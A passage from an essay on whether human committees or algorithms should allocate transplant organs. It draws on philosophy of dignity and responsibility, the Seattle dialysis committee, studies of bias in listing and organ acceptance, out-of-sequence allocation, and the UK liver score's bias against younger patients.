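Tasioulas thinks that a decision no human judged lacks something even when the reasons for it are clear, published and correct. Human judges commit themselves to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to a particular decision as what the law requires. They can therefore take responsibility for that decision, and the person it affects can demand an answer from them. A machine has made no such commitments. Tasioulas thinks answerability is valuable in itself, because even people who lose in court can value having had a judge who took responsibility for the ruling. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that criminal offenders prefer a human judge even when they know that a human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas sees some wisdom in their preference. Experiments can test whether patients feel the same.

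People design machines and decide to use them, so someone is always answerable. Tasioulas accepts this but distinguishes answering to everyone for a system from answering to one person for a decision about them. For example, the officials who wrote a formula for allocating livers did not decide that a particular patient should go without one.

Philosophers call a broader version of this problem the "responsibility gap". Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces it to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Matthias argued that designers cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, so society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do. A European Commission report on self-driving cars later distinguished five gaps. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain it, nobody to blame and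 nobody to pay compensation. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent harm and nobody inclined to take responsibility.

Most of these gaps can be avoided in organ allocation. OPTN and NHSBT can explain their formulas and have a duty to correct them, and a government can arrange compensation. If a formula works as intended and a patient dies, it is harder to say who is to blame, but then perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that demanding someone to blame makes no sense where no suitable person exists. However, a formula cannot provide Tasioulas's direct answerability, which requires a person who decided this case and can explain why.

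Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator, whoever decides must leave a real duty unfulfilled. People may deny that the choice is tragic, accept the responsibility and suffer for it, or pass the choice to someone else, who then suffers instead. Danaher gives the example of social media moderators, who watch traumatic videos so that others don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but delegating to it relieves people only if they also stop holding themselves responsible for the result. Danaher would allow this only for reliable systems that take account of the competing values, and warns that too much delegation could weaken people's moral abilities.

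The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci doubts that people can shed responsibility like this. If hospital managers let a machine allocate their budget and something goes wrong, they seem just as responsible as if they had allocated it themselves. This helps patients, because someone still owes them an explanation, but it leaves the managers with much of the burden that Danaher hoped to lift. Relieving a doctor of having to answer to a dying patient also takes away the patient's chance to ask that doctor why.

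Having a person sign off on a machine's decision may not restore that chance. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise machines can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. Committees can blur responsibility too, since each member can truthfully say after a vote that the decision was not theirs alone. A patient refused a place on the waiting list can still ask to see a member of the team, but a patient ranked low on it has no equivalent option.

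### A fellow mortal

A person who decides whether a patient gets a liver will also die, and might one day need a liver too. Tasioulas doesn't mention mortality, but his argument about reciprocity extends to it easily. In law, reciprocity means that officials and citizens recognise one another as rational agents. A judge decides by the same standards that citizens use to guide their behaviour, listens to their arguments and answers with reasons. In the 2023 lecture, Tasioulas adds that a judge who shows mercy to someone with a terrible childhood can think "there but for the grace of God go I". A program could be designed to hand down the same lenient sentence, but it wouldn't express fellow feeling, because a program doesn't share the human condition.

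Reciprocity of this kind fits some transplant decisions better than others. Patients can't control their bilirubin levels in the way that citizens can adjust their behaviour to the law. But patients can choose to stop drinking, so a team that requires this for listing, and then keeps to that rule, treats them as rational agents.

Mercy is more troublesome in organ allocation than in criminal sentencing. A judge can shorten one prisoner's sentence without lengthening another's, but if a surgeon could move a sympathetic patient up the liver list, someone else would move down. That person might be three hundred miles away, with nobody to plead their case to the surgeon.

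Shared mortality doesn't guarantee sympathy. A surgeon may find it easier to imagine being a colleague with liver cancer than being a homeless drinker. Citizens can also show one another reciprocity without meeting, by adopting a rule that will apply to any of them whose liver fails. In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas notes that people value trial by jury, even if experts would decide better, because their peers are judging them. A transplant committee is much more like a panel of experts than a jury.

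### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The most developed debate about dignity and machine decisions concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wants a ban to preserve "human morality, dignity, justice, and law". Asaro thinks a killing can be lawful only if a person has considered whether it is justified. The paper also quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who called the use of force by unmanned systems in policing an "affront to human dignity". Heyns thinks such a weapon turns its human target into an object, who cannot appeal to anyone for mercy.

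Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser added an argument about motives in 2015. They first deny that a machine could make moral judgements, because, as Susienka reports, they think this takes abilities such as moral imagination that machines cannot have. They then argue that even if a machine chose the same targets as a good soldier, it would not choose them for the right reasons. They compare the machine to a racist who joins a just war to kill people he hates but shoots only legitimate targets. An army would have reason to prefer another soldier, even though the same people would die.

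Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a tactical reason to like such arguments. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, because this principle is less vulnerable to "technological fixes" than the objection that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians. As described in Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, the principle would rule out even weapons that always identified their targets correctly and didn't make war more likely.

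But the principle then needs support from something other than bad results. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, points out that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what needs proving. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. Sharkey (2018) lists among the critics the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who thinks campaigners stretch the idea of dignity too far, since victims suffer the same terror and death whether a pilot or a program chose the target. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that precise autonomous weapons might be better for dignity if they spared people the slow and degrading deaths that imprecise weapons have caused.

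Refusing someone an organ isn't killing them, which weakens the comparison with war. Soldiers have a right not to be killed without justification, whereas no patient has a right to a particular liver, only to fair consideration for it. An army can also hold its fire, while a hospital with one liver and two patients must let one of them go without. Asaro's requirement that someone justify the killing therefore has no direct counterpart in transplantation.

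The arguments about attitudes and motives carry over better, since it is possible to fail to save someone out of contempt or without giving them a thought. The critics' challenge to name the property that makes a machine's decision disrespectful also carries over better. When Britain breaks a tie between two patients by registration number, nobody considers their lives or shows understanding or mercy, yet it is hard to see how this insults the patient who loses.

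### Two refusals, a lottery and a prejudiced committee

Suppose Grace and Daniel each have a 40% chance of living for five years after a transplant, which is too low for listing under Britain's usual threshold. A committee turns Grace down, and a program using the same forecast and threshold turns Daniel down. The reasons are identical, so any difference in respect must come from who decided. Grace can find the committee members and ask them about their decision. But suppose she learns of it from a three-line letter, while Daniel's doctor spends an hour explaining the threshold, answering questions and checking the data for mistakes. Most people would probably think Daniel had received more respect, which suggests that much of what dignity requires can come from the person who delivers the news.

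The result changes if the reason for refusal is that the patient will probably start drinking again. Grace could tell the committee how her life had changed, and its members had to decide whether to believe her. Nobody met Daniel, and this time he does seem to have a complaint, because the decision rests on a judgement about him and not just about his liver.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) similarly thinks it may hardly matter whether a human or a machine diagnoses cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate, but that using a robot judge would sacrifice something important even if its sentences were less biased. In the 2019 paper, Tasioulas is most concerned about decisions that evaluate a person's merit, desert or entitlements. Predicting whether a patient will survive surgery resembles a diagnosis, while deciding whether to trust a patient's promise to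 stay sober is closer to what a judge does.

Lotteries are a harder problem for the view that a human must decide. A lottery has none of the qualities that the dignity arguments require of a decision-maker, yet many people accept it as fair. Danaher discusses three sailors on a raft that can carry only two. Drawing lots seems acceptable because it is unbiased and doesn't rank one life above another. If the draw doesn't degrade the sailor who loses, the absence of a human decision can't by itself degrade a patient.

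A defender of dignity can reply that a lottery involves no judgement about anyone. People choose it because they regard the sailors' claims as equal, so drawing lots shows respect. A program that ranks one patient above another on merit does compare them, and the loser may reasonably want to know who made that judgement. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that machines must never decide, because it applies only to machines that evaluate people, not to those that draw lots or measure how ill someone is.

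The example also counts against inconsistent humans. Tasioulas cites figures from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which one American judge admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another 88%. The book calls this a kind of lottery. This kind is worse than an honest lottery because applicants don't have equal chances, and those who lose may believe that someone weighed their case on its merits. If transplant committees differ as much, some of their patients are in the same position.

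Finally, suppose a committee whose members all despise drug users rejects a woman because she once used heroin. The members are human and mortal, know what death means, and are available to answer questions. Almost anyone would still prefer a program that applied a fair medical threshold, since the program has no contempt for her. Even if that threshold would have excluded her, the committee has wronged her, just as the racist soldier's motives are objectionable although his targets are legitimate. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are therefore right that motives matter apart from results, but a decision made from a bad human motive can be worse than one made without any motive.

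A program can also reproduce contempt that nobody now feels if it learns from the decisions of people who felt it. Tasioulas describes COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to predict reoffending. Black offenders were twice as likely as white offenders to be wrongly rated high-risk. Orwat argues that such systematic discrimination can itself violate dignity, regardless of intent. Feeling no contempt therefore doesn't make a biased program better than the prejudiced committee.

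### Whether dignity could justify more deaths

Both Tasioulas and Susienka accept that other considerations can sometimes outweigh dignity. Tasioulas finds it intelligible to prefer human judges even if their sentences are less sound overall, but leaves open how much accuracy to give up. He also says it would be "perverse" to deny people vital help from machines for the sake of ideal human care they are unlikely ever to get. Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option in an imperfect world.

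Suppose, in the example of 1,500 patients and 1,000 livers, that a country keeps its committees and ten more people die as a result. The 500 patients who go without a liver will at least have had a human decision, but there will be one extra death for every fifty of them. If a machine had decided, each of those fifty would have lost something real, a refusal for which someone could answer. The person who dies, however, loses their life, and has the same dignity as the others. It would be hard to explain to that person's family that the death was accepted so that other patients could be treated with respect.

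Someone might reply that dignity limits what people may do to one person for the benefit of others, and is not a quantity to add up. Tasioulas objects to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whatever produces the most welfare, because it could require feeding a few Christians to lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching. That would be wrong however many people enjoyed it. But a machine that gives a liver to one patient doesn't use the other patient for anyone's benefit, and somebody has to go without whoever decides. The committee's defenders also can't argue that its extra deaths are only failures to save, because the same is true of every patient the machine turns down.

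The two claims are still somewhat different, because a refused patient is asking the people in charge to treat him with respect, while a patient who would have lived under the machine is asking to be rescued. Someone who thinks that respect always comes before rescue could keep the committee however many lives were lost, but would then have to accept 200 extra deaths as readily as ten. Most people who care about dignity will not go that far. They can more easily defend spending money on it, for instance by paying doctors to meet every patient whom a formula turns down, or using it to choose between the committee and the machine when the forecasts are too close to show which saves more lives.

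### Whether a patient may waive the protection

If patients are owed a human decision, they should presumably be free to waive it. Tasioulas describes three forms that a right to a human decision could take, and European law already contains a version of this right. People could be allowed to opt out of a machine's decision or to appeal to a human afterwards, and both leave the choice to them. The third form is a legal ban on the machine's decision, whatever people want. Susienka would let people have an AI judge if they preferred one, and mentions those whom biased officials have repeatedly mistreated.

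Each patient could be allowed to waive a human decision about whether to add them to the waiting list. A patient who distrusts the local committee could ask for a computer program to apply the national criteria, and another could insist on a committee meeting. Patients cannot each choose how they are ranked for a liver, because everyone eligible for it must be placed in a single order. If one patient wants a formula and another wants a committee, and the two methods would put different patients first, one of them will have to accept a method they rejected. Patients can therefore waive a human ranking only together, through a public decision that also binds those who disagree.

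Some of the arguments for human decisions apply even if the patient agrees to let a machine decide. If handing over the decision damages doctors' moral abilities or citizens' sense of responsibility, the patient's consent does not undo the damage. But banning machine decisions for the sake of doctors and citizens would mean overruling a dying patient who wanted the machine to decide because it offered a better chance of a liver.

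## How human committees and surgeons have chosen

The best-known committee to decide who would live met in Seattle in the early 1960s and allocated kidney machines, not organs. It worked rather differently from the people defenders of human decisions usually have in mind, who listen to the patient and can explain their choice.

### The Seattle committee

A dialysis machine cleans the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Before 1960 doctors could use it for only a few sessions, because each one destroyed an artery and a vein. Belding Scribner of the University of Washington then devised a Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm, so the machine could keep people alive for years. The centre that opened in Seattle in January 1962 had three machines, enough for about nine patients. Sanford explains in *What Scribner Wrought* that its founders didn't think doctors should choose among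 the eligible patients, so the county medical society appointed seven unpaid citizens to choose.

Alexander (1962) reported in *Life* magazine that the committee consisted of a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Doctors first screened out anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and advised the committee to refuse children and anyone over 45. The committee then excluded people from outside Washington state, on the grounds that the state's taxpayers had funded the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary. About four candidates remained for each place. To choose among them, the committee considered their age, sex, marriage, children, income, savings, education, job, emotional stability and future potential.

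Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates. One was a housewife whose family could not afford to move to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education, but the banker suggested that this counted against them, because they had provided for their families, so their deaths would cost the public less. The committee chose an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman with three, who was active in his church. The surgeon took the churchgoing as a sign of character. Alexander concluded that a candidate could improve his chances by having many children, getting rid of his money, and falling ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

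In 1967 David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee in a law review article that Sanford quotes. They thought it judged people by the values of middle-class suburbs, and that Seattle was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that wide discretion might have been justified while dialysis was experimental, but for a treatment that worked they preferred every alternative they examined to comparing people's social worth case by case. The committee had discussed choosing patients by drawing straws at its first meeting, and the surgeon nearly voted for it.

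The members were careful, and they knew their information was poor. The state official told Alexander that they were deciding almost by intuition, from reports by the patients' own doctors, who had reason to leave out anything damaging. The housewife wished she could meet the candidates. But the members kept their own names secret and knew the patients only by number, partly to spare doctors from having to choose among their own patients. The surgeon slept better after a committee decision than after a decision about his own patient. Although humans made these decisions, the secrecy left refused patients with nobody to ask for the reasons, and so without the answerability that Tasioulas values in a human judge.

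The committee stopped choosing in 1971, when there was enough money to treat every suitable patient. The following year Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance program, to most people with kidney failure. Doctors then began treating older people, children, drug users and people with mental illness, most of whom they had previously considered unsuitable. The shortage of machines had evidently led doctors to screen patients more strictly than medicine required.

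### Who gets onto the list

A modern selection committee judges each patient separately instead of picking two out of five. It still asks some of the Seattle committee's questions, such as whether the patient will keep to the treatment and who will help at home. Social workers record the answers in long notes, which were hard to study in bulk before LLMs.

In *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to read the notes on adults assessed for a liver transplant at the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and 2023. The model looked for 23 factors, including recent drinking, unstable housing and the lack of a caregiver. Social workers and a transplant doctor had labelled 101 of the notes by hand, and the model matched their labels 86% of the time. It matched them most often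 on unstable housing (98%) and least often on how well patients understood their disease (70%).

The hospital listed about 81% of the 3,704 patients with complete records. With the other recorded factors held equal, current drinking was associated with a chance of listing 14 percentage points lower, doubts about the main caregiver with one 8 points lower, past trauma 7 points and unmanaged mental illness 6 points. Liver cancer was associated with a chance 12 points higher, but a one-standard-deviation rise in MELD, a typical gap between patients, with one only 3 points higher. Trauma may occur alongside something else that worried the committee, but turning someone down for the trauma itself would be hard to defend.

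Asian patients were listed more often than average. Psychosocial factors statistically accounted for 43% of that gap, compared with 37% for measures of liver disease, and all the recorded factors together accounted for 95%. Patients whose race was unknown or undisclosed were listed much less often, and the same factors accounted for only 11% of the difference. A gap may be unfair even if these factors account for it. If social workers write harsher notes about one group, those notes will statistically account for the committee listing fewer of its members. Robitschek and colleagues accept that they cannot separate real differences in patients' lives from differences in how staff describe them. A requirement can also disadvantage some people more than others even when it is applied evenly. For example, women were 38% more likely than the average patient to have no identified main caregiver.

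Committees may relax these standards for the sickest patients. In *Higher Medical Urgency Is Associated With Greater Psychosocial Risk Tolerance*, Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues (2026) examined 2,959 adults already listed for a liver. Among those with a MELD score below 15, 7.8% had a history of not following treatment, compared with 22.2% of those above 35. The share who knew little about transplantation rose from 3.1% to 13.3% between the same groups. Robitschek and colleagues infer that teams tolerate more risk as urgency rises, which would make sense, since the sickest patients have the most to gain.

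Another possible explanation is that committees are equally strict with moderately ill and very ill patients, but more of the very ill have a history of missing treatment. Suppose 10% of the moderately ill and 30% of the very ill have such a history, and a committee refuses half of these patients in each group and nobody else. About 5% of the moderately ill patients on the list would then have such a history, and about 18% of the very ill. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the patients whom the committee refused. In *Epistemic Authority and Trust in Shared Decision Making About Organ Transplantation*, Parker and Chin (2020) say that candidates with higher psychosocial risk are often the sickest, so this explanation should be taken seriously.

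Patients have trouble finding out what standard they must meet. Rivera, Canizares and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Transparency in Kidney Transplant Recipient Selection Criteria*, searched the websites of 255 American kidney transplant centres for 31 criteria, nearly all from an international guideline. They found 206 of a possible 7,905 mentions, or 2.6%. Only 203 of the sites were readable, and among those the figure is 3.3%. Sixty-five centres mentioned money or insurance, five mentioned family and social support, and one mentioned a psychosocial assessment. No centre gave more than six criteria. Some may hand out fuller information on paper, but a patient choosing where to apply would not see it. The standards for joining a list are often much harder to find than the published formula that ranks liver patients.

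### Predicting who will comply

A transplant patient who stops taking anti-rejection drugs may lose the organ, so it is reasonable to ask whether a candidate will take them. Parker and Chin object that committees often lack the data to answer. The best tool they know of is the Stanford Integrated Psychosocial Assessment for Transplantation (SIPAT), a structured assessment of a patient's circumstances and mental health. It can predict rejection episodes and breakdowns in social support, but by 2020 it had not reliably predicted survival in any group of patients, and its developers had tested it mostly on white, well-educated people. Robitschek and colleagues cite SIPAT as having validated the importance of social factors. The two descriptions can both be right, because rejection episodes matter but are often treatable. However, a committee that refuses a patient in order to save lives needs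 to know about survival.

Heavy drinkers are the clearest case of a mistaken prediction. Many hospitals required six months without alcohol before a liver transplant, and patients with severe alcoholic hepatitis often died before the six months were up. French hospitals gave some of these patients transplants without the wait. According to Parker and Chin, this raised their six-month survival rate by more than 50 percentage points. Few returned to drinking, and those who did drank too little to cancel out the long-term benefit.

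Records of refusals could never have revealed this because, as with a declined liver, nobody learns how a refused patient would have done with a transplant. The French doctors could test the rule only by giving transplants to patients it excluded. They learned that refusing such patients was a bad policy, but not which earlier refusals had been mistakes.

Hospitals also have reasons to be strict that have little to do with saving lives. Medicare required them to meet targets for survival after transplantation, and Parker and Chin report that over about ten years more than 20 programmes lost their Medicare funding and another 40 went on probation. The targets counted only patients who had a transplant, not those who died after being refused. A committee that wants to protect its programme will therefore prefer patients likely to be alive a year after surgery, even if others would gain more.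 This is the same mistake the machine made in the example of the 1,000 livers, and committees make it because regulators measure the wrong thing.

There is also evidence of racial bias. Parker and Chin cite research in which clinicians were more likely to find African-American patients "psychologically unfit" for a kidney transplant. Before 2002, when doctors' subjective judgements still affected a patient's place in line for a liver, Black candidates received transplants less often than white ones. That gap closed once MELD replaced those judgements, but only among patients a committee had already listed.

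### Accepting and declining organs

A patient at the top of the waiting list still depends on a surgeon to accept the organ. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital studied more than 160,000 American transplant candidates from 2010 to 2020. MIT (2025) reported that the odds of a doctor accepting a liver offer were 7% lower for Black candidates than for white ones. For lungs, the odds were 20% lower than for white candidates with similar characteristics. If doctors accepted 30 of every 100 offers for white patients, they would accept about 28.5 of every 100 liver offers and 25.5 of every 100 lung offers for Black patients. The gap on a single offer is small, but a patient may need several offers before one succeeds.

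Hammaad Adam, who co-led the study, doesn't conclude that the doctors were prejudiced. A medical condition that the researchers couldn't adjust for may be more common among Black candidates and may justify some of the refusals. Doctors were also more likely to accept an organ when the donor and candidate were of the same race. This concerned the researchers because past inequities have limited donation from minority groups, and therefore the number of such matches.

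A patient's chances also depend on the hospital. A 2020 study in *JAMA Cardiology* found that candidates were more likely to die if their hospital accepted fewer offers. Some of this caution comes from the survival targets that also affect listing. The American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, says that a small change in results can alter a programme's standing, so some programmes decline kidneys that would probably be better for the patient than waiting longer.

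*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) simulates what would happen if hospitals accepted more of the hearts they were offered. Results improved greatly in the simulation, and surgeons' actual choices often matched poorly with how patients fared before and after surgery. This is a reason to suspect that surgeons are too cautious, but a simulation includes only the risks its designers modelled. If a surgeon declined a heart because of something in the donor's scan that nobody entered in the registry, the simulation would count a sound decision as a mistake.

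### Skipping the list

When a surgeon declines an organ, the ranking, not the surgeon, determines who gets it next. In the United States, however, people often set the ranking aside. The 55 organ procurement organisations, regional agencies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals, are supposed to follow the order the computer produces. OPTN calls a departure from that order against policy "allocation out of sequence", as defined in The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025).

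This practice rose from about 1% of allocations in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, according to Wilkerson (2025), *AOOS Workgroup Update*, a letter from the chair of the group that OPTN set up to deal with the problem. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a federal dashboard figure of 15.2% for June 2025. In HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, the median agency's rate for the year to November 2025 was 15.5% overall, with medians of 18.5% for kidneys, 16.1% for livers, 10.7% for lungs and 4.9% for hearts. These medians count small and large agencies equally, so they are not national rates. OPTN's board heard in April 2026 that early data showed a fall since 2025, but the board's published summary gives no percentage.

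The agencies' main defence is that organs deteriorate quickly. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* that nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from dead donors in 2023 went unused, and that many of these were probably fit to transplant at first but became unusable while the agency looked for a hospital to accept them. An agency that expects hundreds of refusals may do better to call a hospital that often takes difficult kidneys. Someone on dialysis then gets a kidney that would otherwise have been thrown away, and the people higher on the list lose nothing, because they would have refused it.

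That defence works only if the agency has good reason to expect the refusals. Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that 4,595 kidneys went out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. Agencies also began abandoning the order sooner, typically at the 28th place on the list instead of the 393rd. Yu's team studied pairs of kidneys from the same donor, one placed in order and the other not. Both kidneys share the donor's age and medical history, so these can't explain why only one was placed out of order. In HCPLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation Necessary or Effective*, Yu adds that the recorded reasons for refusing such kidneys were not overwhelmingly about the donor or the organ, and doubts that quality drives the skipping.

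A *New York Times* investigation, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), found that when agencies skipped patients on the waiting list, the organs often went to patients who were less sick or had waited less time, and sometimes to people who weren't on the list at all. Pollack and colleagues cite several studies that found socioeconomic differences among the recipients of kidneys allocated this way. Individual cases are hard to judge because the record shows where the kidney went, but not whether someone higher on the list would have accepted it in time. Some records don't even show that an agency skipped anyone. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition*, based on transplants from 2021 to 2023, describes cases that agencies had entered under other codes.

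A new formula for allocating lungs may have encouraged people to work around it. HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) reports that out-of-sequence allocation increased after OPTN changed the ranking in 2023. OPTN has proposed changes to make lungs easier to place. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argues that the problem has largely resolved itself, and complains that officials seem to have overridden the unanimous advice of OPTN's lung experts. The median of 10.7% suggests that the problem persisted in 2025, although a full-year figure could hide a fall towards the end.

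OPTN is considering written rules on when an agency may use a faster route to place a kidney. Under the ideas its board discussed in January 2026, according to the meeting summary, a hard-to-place kidney would qualify by meeting set thresholds. Several hospitals could then assess it at once, and it would go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted it. This would save time without letting the agency pick the recipient. Board members also raised physicians' discretion and the expertise of particular centres, which a threshold might not capture.

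### What a committee knows

The best argument for discretion is that people at the hospital know things that aren't in any registry. A file may show that a man missed six appointments last year, but the social worker may know that he had no car and that his daughter has since moved in and drives him. A committee that hears this can list him, even if a rule based on missed appointments would exclude him. Discretion can also work against a patient, for instance if the daughter has told the team in confidence that he is still drinking.

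Committees do seem to act on more than the recorded facts. Without the psychosocial factors, Robitschek and colleagues' model could pick out the listed patient from a random pair, one listed and one not, about 62% of the time. With those factors it managed 72%, when guessing would give 50%. So even a detailed summary of the notes leaves much of the committee's behaviour unexplained. The members may have been responding to facts like the daughter's car, or they may have been inconsistent, and the records fit either explanation. One way to find out would be to give several committees the same full file. If they agreed with one another where the model failed, the missing ingredient would probably be something real in the file. (Researchers have begun to simulate such committees with AI, but the simulated members don't know the patient either.)

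Even Parker and Chin would let a committee refuse someone whose social problems are obvious and insurmountable, and they find the professional societies' basic guidelines reasonable, including those on abstinence and social support. But they want hospitals to believe patients who promise to take their drugs, unless there is rigorous evidence that a transplant would fail. A committee could then still consider the daughter's car, but a general feeling that someone is unreliable would count for less.

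### Letting patients into the room

The patient, who knows most about the missed appointments, is usually absent when the committee decides. In November 2025 Aditya Pawar, Tom Delbanco and Randall Stafford proposed in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that patients should be able to attend. Stafford is a physician and a kidney recipient. According to a summary of their article by OpenNotes (2025), committees often consist only of medical professionals, reach their final decision without the patient or family, and explain it in letters that people describe as vague and technical. Pawar thinks attending should be a right, not a courtesy. The three ask hospitals to try several procedures rather than prescribing one.

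A patient who attends could correct a mistake before losing a place on the list because of it, which is quicker than appealing to a panel afterwards. Under this proposal, the members would also have to give their reasons to the person they were refusing. The Seattle minister often wondered what he would say if he met a man he had voted against, and thought he would tell him his reasons.

But a hearing may favour people who speak well. Alexander noticed that some Seattle doctors wrote better case reports than others, and asked how the committee could avoid being swayed by the writing. Patients differ at least as much in how well they can argue their case, and many would be exhausted, frightened or confused by their illness. By 2023 about a fifth of the liver patients assessed in San Francisco needed a translator. Members might also be less willing to voice doubts about a patient's drinking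 in front of the patient, and could decide the case privately beforehand. Letting a relative or a trained advocate speak could partly remedy some of these problems. The Greenwall Foundation's *Should Patients Participate in Organ Transplant Selection Committee Meetings?* describes a project at Pawar's hospital to explore whether attendance makes the process fairer, more open and more trustworthy in patients' eyes.

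## How allocation formulas have worked in practice

An allocation formula produces the same result whoever runs it, so people outside the transplant service can test it on real or invented patients and see who ranks first. Critics of Britain's Transplant Benefit Score did this and found two serious faults. The first, which took four and a half years to correct, meant that patients with liver cancer rarely got a liver through the score. The second moves younger patients down the list, and a patient group had warned about it three years before the scheme began.

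### From 28 facts to a ranked list

In November 2013 NHSBT set up a working group to find the way of offering livers that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that tested three rankings against the existing arrangement, in which hospitals chose among their own patients. The first ranked patients by need, meaning how soon they would die without a transplant, the second by utility, meaning how long they would live after one, and the third by benefit, the difference between the two. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. The group recommended it in November 2014, and the scheme started on 20 March 2018.

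The original score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* By October 2025, NHSBT's policy listed 16 about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, the blood results also used in MELD and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of their tumours. The donor facts include age, diabetes and cause of death.

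When a liver becomes available, the software leaves out patients who weigh over 20 kg more or less than the donor. It then makes two predictions for each remaining patient. The first comes from a statistical model of survival on the waiting list, and estimates how much of the next five years the patient would live without a transplant. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of being alive during the first year, then 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% in the following years. These add up to an expected 1.2 years. The second model, which draws on the records of past transplants, makes the same estimate for a patient who receives this particular liver. If the chances are now 93%, 91%, 89%, 87% and 85%, the patient can expect to live 4.45 of the five years. The score is the difference:

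TBS = 4.45 − 1.2 = 3.25 years, or about 1,186 days

The software sorts the patients by this number, and the one at the top gets the first offer.

Some of the listed inputs do not affect the score. Donor type (brain death or stopped heart) has no effect because the score is used only for livers from donors with brain death. Inpatient status has had no effect since May 2023 for patients without cancer. The list of inputs is therefore a poor guide to which patients the score favours. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, criticise public explanations of the score for dwelling on these inputs, when the target it predicts often matters more for fairness.

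### Why a 60-year-old comes before a 30-year-old

Leila is 30 and Frank is 60. Both are invented, and both need the same liver.

| Expected years of life | Leila, 30 | Frank, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lifetime, without a transplant | 3 | 0.7 |
| Whole lifetime, with this liver | 33 | 14 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **30** | **13.3** |
| First five years only, without a transplant | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| First five years only, with this liver | 4.4 | 4.4 |
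| **Gain the score counts** | **2.0** | **3.7** |

The liver would do far more for Leila over a lifetime. But the score stops counting after five years, and with a new liver she and Frank are about equally likely to live that long, so both get 4.4. Their scores then differ only because of how long each would live without a transplant. Leila would live longer, which lowers her score, so Frank gets the liver.

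The real figures are similar. When researchers ran the score on the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, those aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for the two groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, but without a transplant the older patients were predicted to survive 263 days and the younger ones 861. Yet both groups had a median MELD of 16, so by their blood tests they were equally ill.

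Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That seems slightly too strong. In the Edinburgh results, many younger patients needed a score above 60 on UKELD, the British index of liver disease severity, before an offer became likely. Patients can score that high, but only when they are very ill. Some older patients could expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list.

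The developers chose five years because data from longer follow-up was not readily available. In 2015 a patient group told them through official channels that the limit would underestimate how much younger patients benefit. Narayanan and colleagues can't explain why nobody acted on this before the 2018 launch or in the 2022 revision. In a 2024 paper, the developers discussed the five-year limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

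There is a case for putting Frank first, since he has about eight months to live and a formula based on urgency would choose him too. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more years of life from the available livers as the first expected benefit of the new system, and a score that counts Leila's 33 years as 4.4 is badly suited to that. Since the score predicts about 4.5 years of life after a transplant for most groups of patients, Narayanan and colleagues conclude that this second prediction hardly affects the ranking. Britain had replaced a simple measure of need with a complicated one, although the main argument for the change was that the new score would also consider survival after the operation.

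The score also does not account for quality of life while waiting. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, a patient who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill by the second year to work or do anything but nap on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide in case life got any worse. Patients who can survive like this for years score lower than those who can't, because the score counts any year they could live without a transplant as a year the transplant would not add.

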